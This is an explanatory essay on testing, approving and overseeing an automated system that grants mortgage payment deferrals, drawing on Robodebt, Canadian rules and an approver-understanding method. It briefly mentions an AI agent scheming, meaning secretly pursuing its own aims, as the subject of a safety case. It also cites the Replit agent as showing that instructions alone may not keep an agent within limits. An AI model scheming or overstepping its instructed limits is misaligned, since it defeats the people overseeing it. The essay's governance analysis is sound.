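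If staff rang every borrower the system marked for refusal and reversed 90% of the wrong refusals in time, the tolerated rate would rise to one in 500, and 1,500 cases would be enough. But the lender would also have to show that its staff catch 90% of the errors, and all this checking would leave it with little work saved, so it would do better to leave refusals to people. The sums of money are invented, and the loss of a home is hard to value in pounds, but the calculation shows how quickly the evidence needed can exceed what an organisation can collect.

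Testing the system on more records doesn't solve the problem of missing context. The lender can measure how much is missing by having staff phone 200 borrowers and ask about anything that might change the right relief. If 24 borrowers mention a decisive fact that isn't in their records, even a system that made the best possible use of the records would be wrong about 12% of the time. It could still score perfectly against an answer key that specialists had written from the same records. The lender has to collect the missing facts or narrow the system's scope, and then judge the system against what borrowers said on the phone.

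Courts and regulators also match their demands to the stakes. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) describes the balancing test the US Supreme Court applied in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). To decide what procedure the government owes a person, a court weighs the government's interest, including the cost, against the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and the probable value of further safeguards. The FDA's draft guidance for drug companies, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), ties the assessment of a model to its risk. According to a summary by the DiMe Society, a digital-medicine organisation, this risk depends on the harm from a wrong decision and how much the model contributes relative to other evidence. By that standard, a lender whose system decides from the record alone needs stronger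 evidence than one whose staff also talk to the borrower.

Canada's federal government uses a points score to determine how much human oversight an automated decision system needs. In the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, departments answer 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about how they manage it. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for managing risk deducts 15% from its risk score. For example, a project with 95 risk points (56%) is at the third of four levels, where a person must make the final decision. The deduction reduces its score to about 81 points (48%), which puts it at the second level, where the system may decide alone.

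When a department can't answer a question, it must choose the lowest-scoring option, so it may face weaker requirements if it knows less about its system's effects. A lender that borrows the method should instead treat an unknown effect as serious until it has investigated.

The level also determines who must approve the system. In an early-2024 copy of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, systems at the two lower levels need no special approval. Systems at the third level, whose effects can be difficult to reverse, need approval from the department's deputy head. Systems at the fourth, whose effects are often irreversible, need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

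### What the approver has to understand

A senior approver may know little about the system and may rely on documents written by other people or by a language model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) proposes that approvers state and defend what they have understood. The proposal is for decisions about the most capable AI models, but a lender could use it too.

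The approver has to understand four things:

- the justification, meaning the claims, argument and evidence that the system is safe enough
- the system and the setting in which it will work
- the decision, including what follows if it is wrong
- the reasons for taking this decision and not an alternative.

If the last is wrong, the other three don't help. A manager might understand every detail of a plan to automate refusals without ever asking whether a better form would make most refusals unnecessary.

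Experts first write an Understanding Basis, which extends the assurance case by explaining why the available understanding is enough for this decision. Among other things, they look for simplifications and ask whether each is close enough to the truth. For instance, the lender might assume that everyone with a return date will go back to work on that date. That may be close enough for a three-month deferral but far too rough for a change to a 25-year loan.

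The approver then writes a Personal Understanding Statement. For each of the four subjects, they must show that they can reason about it, explain it, predict what would happen if something changed, challenge it, and revise it. They may rely on someone else's understanding of a part they can't reconstruct themselves, but must justify that trust. A register lists what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. The verdict on their understanding is "sufficient", "sufficient subject to reservations" or "insufficient".

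Barrett and colleagues also suggest tests of the approver's understanding. In one, the approver explains the system to a colleague without notes, and passes if the colleague can restate the explanation correctly. In another, an expert prepares six changes, and the approver must predict the effect of each and get at least five right or give good reasoning. In a third, an expert plants errors in the analysis for the approver to find. The lender could ask its head of lending what would happen to the error rate if a town's largest employer closed, and compare the answer with test results.

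A team of four tried the method over 12 weeks, supported by a team leader and the method's developer. They played roles at a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent, based on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5, to write code for robots that work beside people. They first tried to reuse Google DeepMind's own case that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing its own aims). This was difficult because the case relied on oversight inside Google, and because reviewers took "severe" to mean more than $1 billion, while the robotics company's limit was $10 million. A lender could have the same difficulty reusing a supplier's evidence from another bank.

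The team could not justify using the agent as first planned. It redesigned the controls and narrowed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to invest in those controls and gather more evidence. Writing the statements also exposed gaps. According to one register, the approver did not understand at all how the team had arrived at its target probability of 1 in 10,000, although the decision depended on it.

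The trial showed that people can produce these documents and that doing so can change a plan. Nobody took the tests, and the trial did not compare the method with ordinary approval, so it did not establish whether the method leads to better decisions. Approvers would also mark some of the tests themselves. Still, a register and a few prediction questions take little effort. If the ministers who approved Robodebt had been asked to explain how the department would work out fortnightly earnings, they might have discovered the averaging.

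### Oversight that doesn't depend on reading the reasoning

Organisations have always had to supervise people whose thoughts they can't inspect. Brookings' *Why AI is just automation* argues that automated systems should be governed much like bureaucracies, with redress for errors, ways to escalate unusual cases, some room for discretion, and audits of records.

The simplest measure is to limit what the system can do alone. The lender's system could be allowed to grant deferrals of up to three months and nothing else. Other software should enforce the limit, because an instruction may not be enough, as the Replit agent showed. If 40% of 20,000 yearly requests qualify, staff still have to handle the other 12,000. The system can also make errors within the limit, and an error rate of 2% in 8,000 deferrals would affect 160 borrowers a year.

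Cases outside the approved scope should go to staff. A fixed rule can identify many of them, such as borrowers who are self-employed or have no return date, so the lender doesn't have to rely on the model to detect cases it can't handle. Referral takes staff time and makes those borrowers wait. This process also misses cases that only look ordinary. If a borrower doesn't mention that her return depends on a contract renewal, neither the rule nor the model has the information needed to refer her.

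The lender can tell the borrower what it plans and wait 14 days before taking a step that is hard to undo, such as adding arrears to the balance and extending the loan. A delay may harm people in urgent need, so the lender should grant a short deferral immediately and delay only the permanent change. Somebody must also use the waiting period to look for errors, or it won't help find them. Robodebt gave people a chance to respond, but many of the letters went to old addresses.

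The lender should also check what happened instead of relying on the system's report. Software can confirm within seconds that the account shows the new payment date. Three months later, staff can check whether the borrower has resumed payments, though they need a comparison group because some borrowers would have recovered anyway. By then a bad decision may already have caused harm, and a three-month check can't detect a debt that becomes unmanageable after two years.

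A stopping rule sets out in advance which results will end automatic decisions. Suppose that each month staff phone 50 randomly chosen borrowers who received automatic deferrals, and the lender stops the system if at least 3 of the 50 deferrals were wrong. If the true error rate is 1%, the rule will cause a needless stop about once in six years. If the rate jumps to 10%, the lender has an 89% chance of stopping the system in the first month. If it rises to only 5%, the lender will take about two months on average to stop the system. A fault that affects one borrower in 500 would probably not show up in the sample for a long time.

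An organisation can stop using an automated system only if people can take over its decisions. Landau and colleagues recommend building an "off-ramp" into every system that affects individuals, so that an agency can give up automation if people can't challenge the decisions well enough. They acknowledge that this is very hard once the agency has spent a lot on development. The lender would have to keep enough trained staff to handle 8,000 extra requests a year, which would reduce the savings from automation.

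### Letting the borrower add the missing fact

The borrower often knows what is missing from the record. Landau and colleagues use "contestability" to mean the ability to challenge a decision effectively. Their recommendations followed a January 2024 workshop with officials, technology companies, academics and advocates. The recommendations concern decisions by American government agencies, but most would also work for a lender.

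People need to know that a system was involved, how it reached the decision and what they would have to show to contest it. The lender could write, "We deferred three payments because you told us you will return to work on 1 September. Please ring us if this is wrong or if we didn't ask about something important." The borrower can correct the date without knowing anything about the model.

People must also be able to raise relevant facts that the system doesn't consider. For example, if the law provides a treatment when it is medically necessary, an agency shouldn't assume that only the factors in its software can show necessity. A borrower should be able to tell the lender about an insurance payment even if the form has no field for it, and whoever hears this must have the authority to change the decision.

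Landau and colleagues recommend that an agency be able to reproduce any decision when someone challenges it, with the same input giving the same output. This is harder with a language model that gives different answers on different runs. The lender should keep the record, the instructions, the exact version and the original output. If a rerun gives a different answer, a person should decide the case from scratch.

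The route must also work for people with little money, time or command of the language, and the organisation should test it with them before launch. These recommendations also apply to systems that officially only advise. If a loan officer may approve only applicants who score above 580, the score decides the case even if a person signs the letter.

Contestability requires staff who have time to listen, and Landau and colleagues note that software could flood an agency with objections. Like any appeals process, it doesn't help people who never reply or don't notice a mistake. A complaint also achieves little if nobody will change the rule. In December 2020, Stanford's hospital system used a formula to allocate its first COVID-19 vaccines, and only five of its 1,300 resident doctors were in the first group. According to Brookings, a review added two more after someone raised this with the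 team in charge.

Combining several of these measures helps most when they fail for different reasons. If two checks each miss 20% of errors independently, only 4% get past both. But if both rely on the borrower's letter and it omits the decisive fact, the second check may miss everything the first one missed.

### The borrower system, from proposal to approval

Suppose a supplier offers the lender a system that would decide all 20,000 requests a year, and reports that the system was right in 95% of past cases. The lender rejects the offer because the system would also decide refusals and permanent loan changes, and the lender could not gather enough evidence for those. Instead, the lender considers the narrower claim about three-month deferrals, and sets the tests and pass marks before seeing any results.

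The pass marks below are illustrative. A real lender would have to derive its own from the harm it is willing to accept.

| Claim | Test | Illustrative pass mark | Response to failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record contains the facts that determine the relief | Staff phone 200 borrowers within the scope and look for decisive facts outside the record | At most 1 borrower with such a fact | Add a question to the form or narrow the scope |
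| The decision changes when the circumstances do | 200 paired cases in which a relevant fact changes | 195 correct | Return the system to the supplier, then test with new pairs |
| The decision ignores irrelevant details | 200 paired cases in which only such details change | 195 unchanged | Return the system to the supplier, then test with new pairs |
| Cases outside the scope go to staff | 300 invented requests of many kinds that the claim excludes | All 300 referred | Add a fixed rule, then test with new requests |
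| At most 2% of automatic deferrals are wrong | A three-month silent run, after which staff phone 300 borrowers to whom the system would have given a deferral | At most 1 wrong | Don't launch; find out why |
| Borrowers can correct a mistake | 30 borrowers try to correct a false date in a sample letter | 27 succeed within five days | Rewrite the letter or add another way to reply |
| The error rate stays low | Staff phone 50 borrowers a month after launch | At most 2 wrong | Stop automatic deferrals and return the work to staff |

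In the first round, staff find decisive facts missing from the record in 24 of the 200 calls, mostly insurance payments and jobs that depend on a contract renewal. The lender adds both to the form, sends borrowers with uncertain renewals to staff, and calls 200 other borrowers. In this second round, staff find no decisive facts missing from the record.

Version 2 of the system then gets only 150 of the 200 relevant pairs right, because it often treats an employer's closure as a temporary problem when the letter is cheerful. The supplier retrains it, and version 3 gets 197 of 200 new relevant pairs right and leaves its decision unchanged in 198 of the irrelevant pairs.

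Version 3 refers 291 of the 300 requests that the claim excludes. The other nine come from seasonal workers, and the system mistakes the start of a possible next season for a confirmed return date. Retraining might fix this, but adding a question to the form and a rule that refers all requests from seasonal workers is quicker and easier to check. With both changes, the system passes on 300 new requests.

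In the silent run, 1 of the 300 deferrals is wrong. The lender can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1.6%, if future borrowers resemble these. In the letter test, only 21 of 30 borrowers correct the date, because the phone menu has no suitable option. When the letter includes a direct phone number, 28 of 30 new participants succeed.

The head of lending now has to decide. She notes in her register that she doesn't know how the model weighs the words in a letter. She accepts this gap because her decision depends on the test results and on limits that other software enforces. But it also depends on whether the deferrals will leave borrowers with more debt in two years, which she doesn't know.

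She therefore records her understanding as sufficient, with reservations. For the first year, the system will handle a random half of the eligible requests and staff will handle the other half, so that the lender can later compare the two groups' debts. She expects about 4,000 automatic deferrals. At the error rate in the silent run, about 13 of these will be wrong, but the number could be as high as 60.

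The approval lasts a year. It ends sooner if the supplier changes the model, the lender changes the form, or the monthly share of letters about closures doubles. The fictional robotics company had stricter terms. Its claim covered three months, and after any change to the model, the surrounding software or the agent's permissions, the agent could not add code until it passed the checks again.

The 700 calls before launch take about 120 hours at ten minutes each, and the monthly checks take another 100 hours a year. If staff would have spent 15 minutes on each of the 4,000 requests, the system saves them 1,000 hours in the first year, though writing the test cases and judging the results could use up much of what remains after the calls and checks. A lender with 1,000 requests a year would save 250 hours, so this amount of testing would probably not be worth it. Such a lender should leave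 the decision to staff rather than lower the pass marks.

### Does the case become paperwork?

An organisation that wants to use a system can write an assurance case to justify using it. Bloomfield warns that assurance work may come to reward producing documents, and that automation could "industrialize" persuasive paperwork. People also tend to believe they understand a complex system until someone asks them to explain it step by step, so a fluent document can satisfy its author and its reader. *De-Risking Automated Decisions* (Caetano, Davis and colleagues, 2022) adds that organisations have an incentive to underestimate risk wherever the assessment leaves room for discretion.

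Bloomfield's remedy is "designed friction", deliberate pauses and tasks that make reviewers engage with the argument. For example, a reviewer might receive a plausible but flawed analysis, or have to defend the case without help from software. The lender could also pay a debt adviser to look for defeaters and give the adviser's report directly to the approver.

These measures should help against carelessness, but there is little evidence yet of how much. They are weaker against an organisation that leaves out unwelcome evidence, as officials did with the warning about Robodebt's averaging. Outsiders need access to the system and the evidence to discover such an omission. They can also check whether the process has ever changed a system or a decision about one. If a lender has reviewed 30 systems and approved them all without narrowing the scope of any or sending any back for repair, its assurance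 cases probably have little effect on what it approves.

### Decisions to leave to people

Some people object that certain decisions shouldn't be automated however good the evidence is. Caetano and colleagues advise organisations to ask whether to use AI for a purpose before asking how. Landau and colleagues argue that some techniques may be incompatible with contestability, and that agencies shouldn't use them where people need to be able to challenge decisions.

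Often the objection to automating a decision is that there is too little evidence that the system works. If a lender would need 15 years of results to justify automatic refusals, it should not automate them now, but a better test could change that. In other cases, more evidence would not resolve the objection. Australia's Robodebt scheme had no legal basis for calculating debts from averaged income, and greater accuracy would not have given it one. A family about to lose its home may also be owed a hearing by someone who can question the rule, make an exception and answer for the result, even if software would make fewer mistakes.

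Keeping a decision with people also has drawbacks, because borrowers wait longer and staff make errors, as most of the judges in the bail study did. For a three-month deferral that the lender can reverse, those drawbacks are a good reason to allow automation once the evidence supports it. For repossession, the objection to automation seems right. An assurance case can't establish which decisions may be automated, because its main claim already assumes that automation is acceptable. Legislators, regulators and the people affected have to decide that before testing starts.
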